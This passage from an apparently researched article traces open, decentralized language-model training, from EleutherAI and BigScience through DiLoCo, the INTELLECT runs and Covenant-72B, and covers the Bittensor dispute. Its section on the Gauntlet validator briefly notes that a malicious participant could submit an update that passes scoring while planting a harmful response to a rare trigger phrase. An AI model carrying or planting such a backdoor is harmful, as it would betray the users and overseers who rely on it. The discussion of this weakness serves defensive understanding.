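Neither group went on to train a larger model, and no similar collaboration has since come close to the frontier. EleutherAI attributes its own case mainly to the difficulty of keeping people. After GPT-NeoX-20B came out, so many of its leaders left that the remaining members sometimes wondered whether the group was finished. Leahy started a company, Conjecture, having concluded that people won't do boring work unless they are paid. Leo Gao, another founder, and Ben Wang, who had built GPT-J with one collaborator, joined OpenAI. Stability AI hired most of the members with experience in image generation, its own field. Stella Biderman, the lead scientist on GPT-NeoX-20B, saw the same difficulty. EleutherAI says it was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for nothing.

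This explains EleutherAI's collapse in activity in 2022 well, but BigScience less well. BigScience didn't build a bigger BLOOM, even though its core engineers had salaries throughout and almost 70% of respondents to the survey said they would join a follow-up project.

EleutherAI didn't return to record-sized models after it began paying researchers, which suggests that unpaid work hadn't been the main obstacle. Biderman spent the summer of 2022 planning to turn the group into a non-profit institute, with support from Stability AI. By 2023, 20 researchers could work there full-time, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*. The institute's main release of that period was Pythia, a set of models for studying how abilities develop during training, and the largest of them was smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B. EleutherAI's members had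 wanted a public GPT-3 so that they could do research on it, and by the end of 2022 other groups had released models that large.

The growth of training runs best explains why nobody has caught up since. Training Grok 4 took about 1,300 times as much computing as training BLOOM, and would have taken more than 400 years on BLOOM's 384 chips. A cloud company may lend 96 chips for publicity, and a government may lend a seventh of a supercomputer for a few months, but neither has an obvious reason to give away half a billion dollars' worth of computing. When France later decided to spend €40 million on extending Jean Zay, the head of the agency that owns the machine told CNRS, the national research centre, that this equalled all previous investment in it. The original machine therefore cost less than a tenth of the estimated cost of Grok 4's final run.

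Both groups stopped earlier than model size can explain, though. In 2023 a generous sponsor might still have been able to afford a model several times larger than BLOOM, but by then EleutherAI had lost people and changed its aims, and BigScience had reached the end of its planned year.

BigScience held its closing workshop in late May 2022, about six weeks before releasing BLOOM, and continues only through offshoots such as BigCode, which works on models for programming. EleutherAI is still a research institute. It studies how open models work internally and how to make them behave as intended, and campaigns for researchers outside a few companies to have access to them. Volunteers have since put more of their effort into work that needs little computing, such as writing example conversations for the OpenAssistant project, while public institutes have trained open models with paid staff.

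## INTELLECT-1 to INTELLECT-3: training across data centres over the internet

EleutherAI and BigScience each depended on a single lender with enough chips in one place. If machines in different places could train a model together, a project could combine computing power from many smaller lenders instead. Prime Intellect, a start-up that rents out AI chips and writes training software, tried this in 2024 with INTELLECT-1. Its engineers first had to find a way to train over the slow connections between the machines.

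### Why ordinary training is too slow over the internet

Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 over home connections would take 5,000 years because of the time needed to exchange gradients. Gradient values are usually 32-bit numbers, and each node has to send its own values and receive the combined ones. With 671 billion parameters, each exchange moves 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits, or about 43 trillion bits. That takes about 8 days at 60 megabits per second, and the training needs about 235,000 exchanges.

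Faster chips would hardly help, because they would spend nearly all their time waiting for data. Engineers have to make the nodes exchange data less often, send fewer bits each time, or keep computing while it is in transit.

### DiLoCo: exchanging less often

INTELLECT-1 used a method from Google DeepMind called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe it as a loop:

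1. Every node starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each node trains its copy alone, on its own share of the text, for a fixed number of steps (500 in the main experiment). Node *i* ends up with weights θᵢ.
3. Each node calculates its pseudo-gradient, θ − θᵢ. The nodes exchange these and take the average, Δ.
4. An "outer step" uses Δ to update θ, and every node begins the next round from the result.

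If the outer step only subtracted Δ from θ, the new weights would be the average of all the nodes' weights. Federated averaging, an older method, does this, but it performed poorly in the DeepMind experiments. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. Changes that are consistent across nodes and rounds then build up, while changes that point in different directions tend to cancel out.

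The main experiment used eight nodes and a partly trained model with 150 million parameters. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better). Ordinary data parallelism reached 15.30 with the same amount of computing and text, although its nodes exchanged data 500 times as often. Making the same updates one after another gave a better result, 14.72, but took eight times as long. Exchanging data less often raised perplexity surprisingly little, by only 2.9% when the nodes trained alone for 1,000 steps between exchanges instead of 50.

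### Fewer bits and less waiting

Nodes can also send less precise numbers. For INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's software divided the range within six standard deviations of the average value into 256 intervals and sent only the number of the interval each value fell into, which takes 8 bits instead of 32. The nodes still added the values in 32 bits to avoid losing too much precision. Because they exchanged data only once every 100 steps and used a quarter of the bits each time, the nodes sent 400 times less data than in ordinary training.

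*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of DiLoCo that cuts the values the nodes exchange to 4 bits and divides the model into fragments of three layers each. The nodes exchange one fragment at a time on a staggered schedule, so the connection never carries the whole model at once. They keep training while a fragment is in transit, then blend the combined version into their own when it arrives. In a test with a billion-parameter model and two nodes, this matched the quality of ordinary training while exchanging 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. The time savings are less certain because they come from a simulation. It suggests that a model with 100 billion parameters would need a connection of 1 to 5 gigabits per second to keep its chips busy 95% of the time, compared with about 300 for ordinary training.

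In the DeepSeek-V3 calculation, exchanging every 500 steps reduces the 5,000 years to about ten, and sending 4-bit values reduces that to a little over a year. At 4 gigabits per second, the speed of INTELLECT-1's fastest links, all the exchanges together would take about a week.

Memory remains a problem because DiLoCo is a form of data parallelism, so every node must hold a full copy of the model. The weights and the optimiser's running averages take about 12 bytes per parameter, or 8 terabytes for DeepSeek-V3, so each node would need the memory of about a hundred H100s.

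### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 on 1 trillion tokens in 42 days, from 10 October to 22 November 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) states that the run began with four nodes and had at most 14 at a time. Each node had eight H100s, so the run used at most 112 chips at once.

Thirty companies and individuals contributed computing from North America, Europe and Asia. They included Hugging Face, Arcee AI and people known only by their online names. In its launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, Prime Intellect invited anyone to contribute through its platform. But a contributor had to supply a full node of H100s, and the nodes communicated over a private network that outsiders could join only with the operator's permission. The run therefore relied on donated computing from approved participants, while Prime Intellect's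 staff and a few partners did most of the engineering.

The donations were modest by industry standards. If all 112 chips had run for the full 42 days, renting them at $2 per chip-hour would have cost about $226,000. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of this kind of training, contrasts INTELLECT-1 with Meta's Llama 3, which used 16,000 H100s and 15 trillion tokens. The largest version of Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters. By the rule of six, training that version took about 600 times as much computing as training INTELLECT-1.

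The nodes trained alone for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then stopped to exchange pseudo-gradients. How long they stopped for depended mostly on how far apart they were:

| Location of the nodes | Computing | Typical exchange | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 38 min | 1.7 min | 96% |
| United States and Europe | 38 min | 6.4 min | 86% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 38 min | 7.8 min | 83% |

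Prime Intellect had expected each exchange to take less than a minute, but fast connections sometimes became slow for no apparent reason. The nodes passed data around a ring, so the slowest link held up all the others. The software therefore kept measuring the speed between every pair of nodes and rearranged the ring to avoid the slowest links.

Machines also joined and left during the run. Each node sent a signal every two seconds, and the software dropped any node that was silent for six. A new node spent 30 to 60 minutes downloading the current model while the others waited. This worked well when nodes joined or left gradually, but when four of twelve disappeared at once, training became unstable and the engineers went back to a saved copy of the model.

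INTELLECT-1 was about as good as open models from a year or two earlier. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Two of Meta's 2023 LLaMA models, trained on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1% with 7 billion parameters and 46.9% with 13 billion. The models learned from different text, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DiLoCo. Epoch AI compared INTELLECT-1 with models trained using a similar amount of computing and found it roughly matched Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small Chinese model from about the same time. Epoch AI concluded that low-communication training had slightly reduced the model's quality.

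### The cost of adding nodes

INTELLECT-1 never had more than 14 nodes, but a volunteer project might need thousands. With DiLoCo, each chip contributes less to training as the number of nodes grows, because more copies of the model drift apart between exchanges.

Google researchers Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) made the most careful measurements. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, they trained models of seven sizes with both DiLoCo and ordinary data parallelism, tuning the settings each time. With eight nodes, DiLoCo's prediction error was 3.9% higher than ordinary training's at 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With two nodes, its error was slightly lower than ordinary training's at 2.4 billion parameters, and again in two larger runs at 4 and 10 billion. The researchers didn't try eight nodes above 2.4 billion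 parameters, and their nodes exchanged updates every 30 steps, more than three times as often as INTELLECT-1's.

Error falls so slowly as models grow that removing even 1% of it takes a lot of computing. Epoch AI interprets these results as meaning that DiLoCo on eight nodes needs 1.5 times as many FLOP to produce an equally good model. This multiple appears to be smaller for large models. In the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, error is proportional to N^−0.095, where N is the number of parameters. The computing grows with N², because a larger model is also trained on more text. By this formula, closing the 3.9% gap would take 2.2 times as much computing, and closing the 1.1% gap would take about 1.3 times as much.

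Epoch AI also extrapolated to 10,000 nodes and got a sixfold loss, consistent with losing another factor of 1.5 for every eightfold increase in nodes. Matching Grok 4 would then take about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation naive, and it could be wrong in either direction. The loss might be smaller for frontier-scale models, since the gap narrowed as models grew. It might also be much larger, since going from 16 nodes to 64 in the original DiLoCo experiments quadrupled the computing but barely changed the perplexity. Ordinary training also gains less and less from larger batches, so DiLoCo doesn't account for all of this loss, but a project with thousands of small contributors would have the problem whatever the cause.

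The loss depends on the number of separate copies of the model, so an operator can limit it by using fewer, larger nodes. Ten data centres with a thousand chips each should lose far less than 10,000 owners of one chip each. DiLoCo therefore suits a few institutions better than a crowd of volunteers, even if every volunteer has enough memory for the model.

Bandwidth is less of a limit than it was in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that sending only a quarter of the values, at 4 bits each, would allow a model eight times the size of INTELLECT-1, which would take 64 times as much computing to train well. SparseLoCo, the method used to train the later Covenant-72B, uses this kind of compression. Exchanging data while computing continues would roughly double the possible model size again. Together, these changes would allow a model with 160 billion parameters and a training run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP,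 a thirtieth of Grok 4's. Epoch AI thinks further improvements could make even frontier-scale runs technically possible, and expects projects to run short of chips before bandwidth.

### Why reinforcement learning splits more easily

Reinforcement learning needs much less communication than pretraining, because separate worker machines can generate the model's answers. Each worker downloads the current weights and sends its answers back as text. Workers calculate no gradients, so they need much less memory than pretraining nodes.

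Prime Intellect used this division of labour to train INTELLECT-2 in spring 2025 (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). The company started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further on mathematics and programming problems. In each round, outside workers generated 16 answers to each of 256 problems, and a program marked every answer right or wrong. A central cluster then compared the answers to each problem and updated the weights.

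Sending out the 62 gigabytes of new weights took 14 minutes on average. To avoid losing that time, the workers kept answering problems with an older version of the model while the central cluster trained the next one, a method called asynchronous reinforcement learning. It works because a correct answer can still be a good example even if a slightly outdated model produced it. Before the main run, Jaghouar and colleagues tested the method on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training on answers from weights up to four updates old improved the model as much as training on answers from the current weights.

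The workers did roughly four times as much computing as the central cluster, partly because the model learns nothing from a problem when all 16 answers are right or all are wrong. The software discarded such problems, and the workers had to generate more. The share of the work that outsiders can do should rise as models take on harder tasks and succeed less often.

Anyone could join INTELLECT-2 without approval, so some workers might have cheated, for example by using a smaller model or cutting answers short. Each worker therefore had to send a compressed record of the model's internal values along with its answers. Prime Intellect ran a random sample of the answers through the real model and compared its internal values with the workers' records. The software also chose which problems each worker got, so that nobody could pick the easy ones. Because the model can process all of an answer's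 tokens at once instead of producing them one by one, checking an answer can be up to 100 times faster than generating it, but pretraining has no such shortcut.

Epoch AI counts more than 800 nodes that generated answers for INTELLECT-2. The technical report's acknowledgements list 18 contributors by name or pseudonym, which suggests that a few people supplied many nodes each. The nodes didn't need data-centre chips, but the model's weights take up 62 gigabytes, more than a gaming card usually holds, so a home user would have needed several cards working together.

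INTELLECT-2 was only slightly better than QwQ-32B, the model it started from. It scored 78.8% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, up from QwQ-32B's 76.6%. The two were practically equal on the 2025 competition, and INTELLECT-2 was a little worse at following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gain to QwQ-32B having already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, which left little room for improvement. The result shows that the logistics worked over two weeks, but it is weaker evidence of how much outsiders' machines could add to a strong model.

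Prime Intellect also kept control of the central parts of the system, including the training cluster, the checkers, and the servers that distributed weights and assigned work. At frontier scale, the operator would need its own very large training cluster and a frontier-scale pretrained model to start from.

### INTELLECT-3: back to a single cluster

In November 2025, Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-3, its largest and most capable model. It trained this one entirely in a single cluster, on 512 Nvidia H200 chips.

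| | INTELLECT-1 | INTELLECT-2 | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | November 2024 | May 2025 | November 2025 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 32 billion | 106 billion (12 billion active at a time) |
| Started from | random weights | Alibaba's QwQ-32B | Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air base model |
| Work done on outsiders' machines | pretraining | generating answers | none |

INTELLECT-3 scored 88.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 64.9% for INTELLECT-2. On a programming test, it scored 8 percentage points higher than the version of GLM-4.5-Air that Z.ai, another Chinese company, had post-trained itself. Outsiders could still take part, but by contributing tasks for the model to practise on. According to Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3*, the company's public library had more than 500 tasks, and the run used only a small fraction of them.

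The technical evidence doesn't show that Prime Intellect found pooled training unworkable. INTELLECT-3 used the same asynchronous method as INTELLECT-2. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) write in *INTELLECT-3* that the part of the system that generates answers could be extended across several clusters.

A single cluster had practical advantages. When new weights were ready, the machines generating answers paused briefly to load them, then continued the same answers, so their weights were rarely far out of date. That would be much harder if every update took 14 minutes to arrive. The tasks had also become more complicated. INTELLECT-2's workers ran short programs on their own machines, and Jaghouar and colleagues had warned that harder programming tasks would need stronger safeguards. For INTELLECT-3, the company built a system that could run thousands of untrusted programs at once in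 isolated environments, which is simpler on machines it controls.

Prime Intellect could also afford the chips. Using 512 of them for two months is about 740,000 chip-hours, or roughly $1.5 million at the H100 price of $2 an hour (H200s usually cost somewhat more). The company had announced $15 million in funding that February. INTELLECT-3 is therefore evidence that a company that can afford a cluster will prefer it to strangers' machines, even if it has already built the software to use those machines, though groups without the money don't have that choice.

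In 2026, Prime Intellect moved further towards selling training to companies. Its list of announcements up to early June includes Lab, a platform on which customers train their own models, and a partnership with Nvidia on open models, but no new run on pooled computers. The last such project listed is SYNTHETIC-2, from mid-2025, in which contributors' machines generated four million worked answers as training data. Intel Capital, an investor in the company, reports more than 6,000 customers. Sacra's *prime intellect* reports that by October customers could retrain all of a model's weights on chips that Prime Intellect manages. Press coverage collected in Toolradar's *Prime Intellect in the Media* describes the company as a "neocloud", a new kind of cloud provider specialising in AI, and reports that investors valued it at $1 billion in July.

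This change probably has more to do with paying customers than with technical limits. Customers want training to be fast and reliable, and they may not want strangers' computers to handle their models. When it launched INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect planned to move on to larger open models and a marketplace where anyone could contribute machines. Other groups took up pooled pretraining instead. By the end of 2025, Covenant AI was training a model seven times the size of INTELLECT-1 over the internet.

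## Covenant-72B: open entry, paid participants

Covenant AI, a start-up, began training Covenant-72B on 12 September 2025 and released it in March 2026. Unlike in INTELLECT-1's run, anyone with suitable machines could join, and participants earned cryptocurrency for useful work. The run is a much larger test of whether strangers can pretrain a model together, but because participants were paid, it doesn't test how much computing people will give for free.

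### The size of the run

Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters, and its training text, mostly web pages, came to about 1.1 trillion tokens, according to Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*. By the rule of six, the training took:

6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

Training Covenant-72B took eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 and slightly more than BLOOM, but only about a thousandth as much as Grok 4. At the price per FLOP implied by Grok 4's estimated $490 million training cost, that computing would cost about $470,000.

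The token count is an estimate. Participants ran their own copies of the training software, which they could modify, and sent back only model updates. According to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from early in the run, the company calculated the total from the number of active participants and the amount of text their machines should have processed, then corrected for failed uploads.

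Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of exchanging updates, so the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing. At that pace, the run's 6,190 rounds would take about three months. INTELLECT-1 was a seventh of the size, but its nodes stopped for several minutes each time they exchanged updates.

### SparseLoCo: sending one value in 64

In DiLoCo, the method behind INTELLECT-1, each node sends a pseudo-gradient with one value for every weight in the model. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, introduced a variant called SparseLoCo, in which nodes send only the largest values. For Covenant-72B, a round went as follows:

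1. Every node starts from the same weights, θ, and trains alone for 30 steps. Node *r* ends up with weights θᵣ, so its pseudo-gradient is Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ.
2. The node adds most of what it left unsent in earlier rounds, eᵣ. The sum is aᵣ = Δᵣ + 0.95eᵣ.
3. It divides aᵣ into blocks of 4,096 values, keeps the 64 largest in each block (ignoring their signs) and rounds each of these to one of four levels. The result, sᵣ, is the update it sends.
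4. It saves the rest for the next round: eᵣ = aᵣ − sᵣ.
5. All nodes download the same set of updates, calculate the average, s̄, and change the shared weights to θ − αs̄. The step size α was 1 for most of the run. Late in training, when progress had slowed, the engineers reduced it to 0.65.

An uncompressed block of 4,096 values at 32 bits each takes up 131,072 bits. SparseLoCo sends only 64 values per block, each with 2 bits for its level and 12 for its position, since 12 bits can distinguish 4,096 positions. The compressed block is therefore 64 × 14 = 896 bits, about 146 times smaller. Positions take up most of those bits. A more efficient code could describe each position in about 7.4 bits, but Lidin and colleagues found that it slowed the system down too much. The nodes also exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, so each sent about 4,400 times less data than if it had sent full 32-bit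 gradients at every step.

The nodes leave out 98% of the values each round but carry the unsent part forward, which reduces the harm. Without this, a weight that needs to move a little in the same direction every round might never have one of the 64 largest values in its block. These small changes instead build up until they are large enough to send, while the factor of 0.95 makes old ones fade.

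Sarfi and colleagues found that this also does much the same job as DiLoCo's momentum. They compared the methods on models with 512 million parameters, using eight nodes and exchanging updates every 15 steps:

| Method | Values sent | Size of one update | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism (exchange at every step) | 100% | 1,020 MB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 512 MB | 2.76 |
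| SparseLoCo | 3.1% | 17 MB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.8% | 5 MB | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo came close to ordinary training when nodes sent 3.1% of the values, but did worse than DiLoCo when they sent 0.8%. Covenant-72B's nodes sent 1.6% and trained for twice as long between exchanges. These results make it plausible that Covenant-72B lost a little quality, but measuring the loss would require training the same model again in an ordinary data centre.

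Even after compression, an update to Covenant-72B was about 2 gigabytes. Each node had to upload only its own update but download everyone else's, up to 40 gigabytes per round. Lidin and colleagues report that this exchange took 70 seconds on connections limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At that download speed, 40 gigabytes would take more than ten minutes, so the actual connections were probably faster. The downloads also grow with the number of nodes whose updates go into the model. With 200 nodes instead of 20, each would have to download about 400 gigabytes per round, unless the operator changed the method.

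### How Gauntlet checks strangers' work

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe a way to check updates without repeating every participant's calculation. Their system, Gauntlet, tests whether an update improves the model. A separate machine, the validator, measures the model's prediction error on a small sample of text, applies a scaled-down version of the node's update and measures again:

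score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

L is the prediction error, D the sample of text, Δ the node's update and β the scale. A positive score means the update reduced the error.

A single score is not very informative, because a node can do well in one round and badly in the next. The validator also has time to test only a few nodes per round. It therefore ranks the tested nodes against each other and keeps a running rating for each, like a chess player's.

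A participant might try to collect the reward without doing the work. Every update is publicly readable, so a node could copy another node's, or one owner could register twice and submit the same update under both names. Gauntlet makes this harder by assigning each node its own portion of text in every round. The validator scores the update on some of the assigned text and on text chosen at random. Training usually helps a model most with the text it has just seen, so an honest node's update should help more on the assigned text than on the random text. A copied update should not, and over many rounds the copier's score falls.

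The validator also runs quicker checks on many more nodes. It checks whether each node's update arrived on time and in the right format, and compares a few of the node's weights with the validator's own to see whether the node has fallen behind. It combines the results of all its checks into a final score, which determines the node's pay and whether its update goes into the model. For Covenant-72B, the software also rescaled the updates relative to their median norm, a measure of overall size, so that no node could dominate the average by sending enormous values.

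Covenant AI's team, then called Templar, had first used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. It did about as well as a model trained conventionally for the same number of steps, and it learned faster for the first half of the run. Lidin and colleagues suggest that, to earn more, participants had processed more text than the standard software required or had tuned the software. This restores a little of the individual initiative that helped Linux. During the larger run, Covenant AI shortened the rounds when it noticed that participants had become faster.

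Gauntlet makes careless or lazy work unprofitable, but it does not prove that an update is safe. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious participants may escape detection, and that a node can send one bad update before its rating drops. Rescaling limits the size of such an update but not what the model learns from it. The score depends on average error over a sample of ordinary text, so an update could in principle improve that average while also training the model to respond harmfully to a rare phrase that isn't in the sample.

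The scheme also depends on whoever runs the validator. Several validators can score the same nodes, and each must deposit tokens that it can lose for misbehaviour. But in this version, the validator with the largest deposit chose which updates everyone used and kept the saved copies of the model that new or lagging nodes needed. Covenant-72B's size sometimes made the validator unstable, for instance when it ran out of memory, and participants could then fall out of sync. The nodes also exchanged all their updates through online storage rented from Cloudflare. This meant they didn't have to connect to each other directly, but a Cloudflare outage could have stopped the run.

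### How good the model was

In the Covenant-72B report, Lidin and colleagues compared their model with two others trained over the internet and several trained in data centres. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on four of the seven tests, without worked examples in the prompt. The FLOP totals are calculated using the rule of six.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Psyche Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
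|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it trained | internet | internet | internet | data centre | data centre |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| FLOP | 6.0 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
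| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B was clearly the best of the three internet-trained models, but more computing doesn't automatically produce a better model. The Psyche Foundation trained Psyche Consilience with approved participants, using a method that compresses updates but exchanges them at every step. Training used nearly five times as many FLOP as INTELLECT-1, yet the model scored lower on every test. Its 24.2% on MMLU is no better than guessing, since each question has four options. Lidin and colleagues tested the model from the project's first run and describe the project as still under way, so these scores may not be final.

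The comparison with the data-centre models is closer. Covenant-72B beat LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, on two of the seven tests, and beat K2, from the open research project LLM360, on three. It took the lead on MMLU only in the last 1.3% of training, when the engineers switched from web pages to a selected mix of instructions, code, mathematics and other text. Before that it scored 62.5%, below both other models. That switch, rather than anything about pooled training, probably explains the lead.

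Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are "not fully controlled", because the models differed in their text, training recipes and amount of training. LLaMA-2-70B used about 1.7 times as much computing as Covenant-72B, but Covenant-72B was trained on newer, carefully filtered web text. The results show that open entry and heavy compression didn't ruin the model, though they may still have made it worse.

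Covenant AI also made a chat version by training the finished model itself, outside the shared run, on about 15 billion more tokens of example conversations and tasks. The chat version scored much higher than K2's on IFEval, a test of instruction following (64.7% against 45.5%), but lower on school mathematics problems (63.9% against 79.0%).

All these models were old or weak by the standards of 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people would have been pleased to use a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but it was "a bit old fashioned in 2026". He wrote in *ImportAI 449* that the run used about 160 chips, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for a frontier model. He still thought the method was worth following, and could imagine models trained this way running on people's own devices while the strongest models stay in the cloud.

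### Who could take part

Covenant AI presents the run as proof that "fully democratized" participation works at this scale. The company didn't choose who could join, but it told prospective participants that they would need at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, or something equivalent, to be competitive. Renting eight H100s, which are older and cheaper than B200s, costs about $35,000 for three months at $2 an hour each. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, reported that the contributors used "commodity hardware", but Lidin and colleagues claim only that the contributors used commodity internet connections.

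The requirement follows from SparseLoCo's use of data parallelism, in which each participant trains a full copy of the model. For Covenant-72B, that takes about 870 gigabytes of memory, more than eight H100s have. Several of the same researchers have tried to reduce the memory each participant needs. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combines SparseLoCo with pipeline parallelism, so that some participants hold a full copy while groups of smaller machines split one between them.

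Accounts of the run mention both "about 20" participants, which is the number per round, and "more than 70", which is the number over the whole run. At least 70 different node identities contributed in total. The software accepted at most 20 updates per round. On average, 24.4 nodes submitted an update each round and 16.9 of those updates went into the model, so almost a third went unused. Covenant AI kept a few more nodes active than it needed so that the extras could replace any that dropped out.

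Lidin and colleagues call 70 a lower bound on the number of participants, since an identity can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can also register several identities, and Gauntlet's payments rise faster than the score partly to discourage owners from splitting their chips among them. The number of separate people or companies could therefore be higher or lower than 70. At any moment, the model depended on about 17 well-equipped nodes, only slightly more than INTELLECT-1 had at its peak.

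### Payment in tokens

Participants earned tokens for their work, so they were not volunteers in the usual sense. The tokens came from Bittensor, a network that uses a blockchain (a shared public ledger) to pay people for AI-related work. Bittensor consists of projects called subnets, each with its own task and scoring rules. The network regularly issues new tokens, known as emissions, and divides them among the subnets, whose validators decide how much each participant gets. Covenant AI ran its pretraining on subnet 3 and had two other subnets, one for renting out computing power and one for reinforcement learning.

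Unlike someone who donates computing, a Bittensor participant earns tokens after each useful round, whether or not the whole project succeeds. Nobody had to raise the full cost in advance. But newly issued tokens pay for electricity and chips only while investors are willing to buy them, so the budget depended on the price of Bittensor's main token, TAO, and on the subnet's popularity.

Payment didn't always bring in enough machines. Covenant AI had planned to train the model on at least 1.2 trillion tokens of text. About midway through the run, it had too few nodes to reach that target on schedule, so the engineers extended the schedule by holding the learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the weights) constant for 13,500 steps.

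The network as a whole also doesn't reliably pay for good work. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), an analysis of nearly two years of data from all active subnets, found that earnings depended strongly on how many tokens people had staked and only weakly on their performance. This evidence predates Covenant-72B and isn't specific to subnet 3, where Gauntlet was meant to tie pay to the quality of updates. But Gauntlet could only divide up the tokens that the network sent to the subnet, and had no influence over how many it sent.

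### The break with Bittensor

In March 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, presented the model with Jacob Steeves, a Bittensor co-founder who goes by "Const" and co-authored the Gauntlet paper (TAO Daily, *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI’s TGIF*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised the project, and TAO rose 90% that month. Covenant AI left the network a few weeks later.

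Dare announced the exit on 9 April, and Bittensor's TAO token fell 15% within two hours. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) quotes Dare calling Bittensor's promise that nobody controls the network "a lie". Three people formally have to approve changes to the network, but Dare said Steeves effectively controlled all three votes and made changes whenever he liked. Dare also accused Steeves of cutting off emissions to Covenant AI's subnets, taking away the team's power to moderate its own chat channels, shutting down its subnet infrastructure and selling tokens to pressure the company during the dispute.

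Steeves denied most of this in a post the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had no power to suspend emissions. He said he had sold some of his tokens in the three subnets because they weren't running and were destroying nearly all the tokens meant for participants. The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. Steeves admitted temporarily preventing Dare from deleting posts, but said Dare had been removing honest criticism. He said he didn't know what the accusation about infrastructure referred to, and he did not answer the broader charge that he controlled the network's upgrades.

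On the day of the exit, an anonymous website published what it described as leaked documents and blockchain records. According to Unchained's summary, the site claimed that Steeves's infrastructure had produced 38 of the network's 41 upgrades since 2023, and that the other two signatories had approved them within minutes. The claim would support Dare's account, but it comes from unnamed people who evidently opposed Steeves. Among Bittensor's supporters, TAO Times' *Breaking of the Covenant* called the accusations unjustified and blamed Dare for walking out just after the subnet's total value had risen from $20 million to $100 million. Other critics objected that Covenant AI had given its own community no warning.

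The two accounts of the emissions conflict less than they seem to, because Steeves accepted that selling a subnet's tokens reduces its emissions. He argued that anyone who holds tokens can do the same. If so, he needed no special control over emissions to reduce Covenant AI's funding, because any large enough investor can do it by selling. EleutherAI had depended on one cloud company for its chips. Covenant AI used chips from many owners, but it still depended on one network, and to some extent on one investor, for the money to pay those owners.

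### After the exit

Steeves apologised on 11 April for token holders' losses, according to MEXC's *Bittensor Co-Founder Apologizes as Covenant AI Exit Sends $TAO Crashing* (2026). Participants began reviving the three subnets from Covenant AI's open-source code. Steeves also proposed making subnet owners lock up tokens for a fixed time, so that investors could see in advance if an owner was preparing to leave.

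Two days later, Steeves relaunched subnet 3 as Teutonic, where participants compete with rival models instead of pooling updates in a single training run. Entrants submit complete models, and the one with the lowest prediction error on 10,000 samples receives all the subnet's emissions until another beats it, TAO Daily reports. Steeves said the subnet would go on to train a model with 1 trillion parameters. The subnet started from a model with 0.9 billion and has since produced one with 10 billion, available for download as dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*.

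Covenant AI said when it left that it would continue its work elsewhere and announce new projects soon. In July 2026 its researchers published a revision of the SparseLoCo paper under the company's name, which includes tests on a small model that uses only part of its weights at a time. But the company doesn't appear to have started a larger run. OpenAgents' *OAPN #3* reports that some people connected with Templar have moved to OpenAgents, which is building its own computing network. The dispute doesn't affect Covenant-72B, because Covenant AI released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them.

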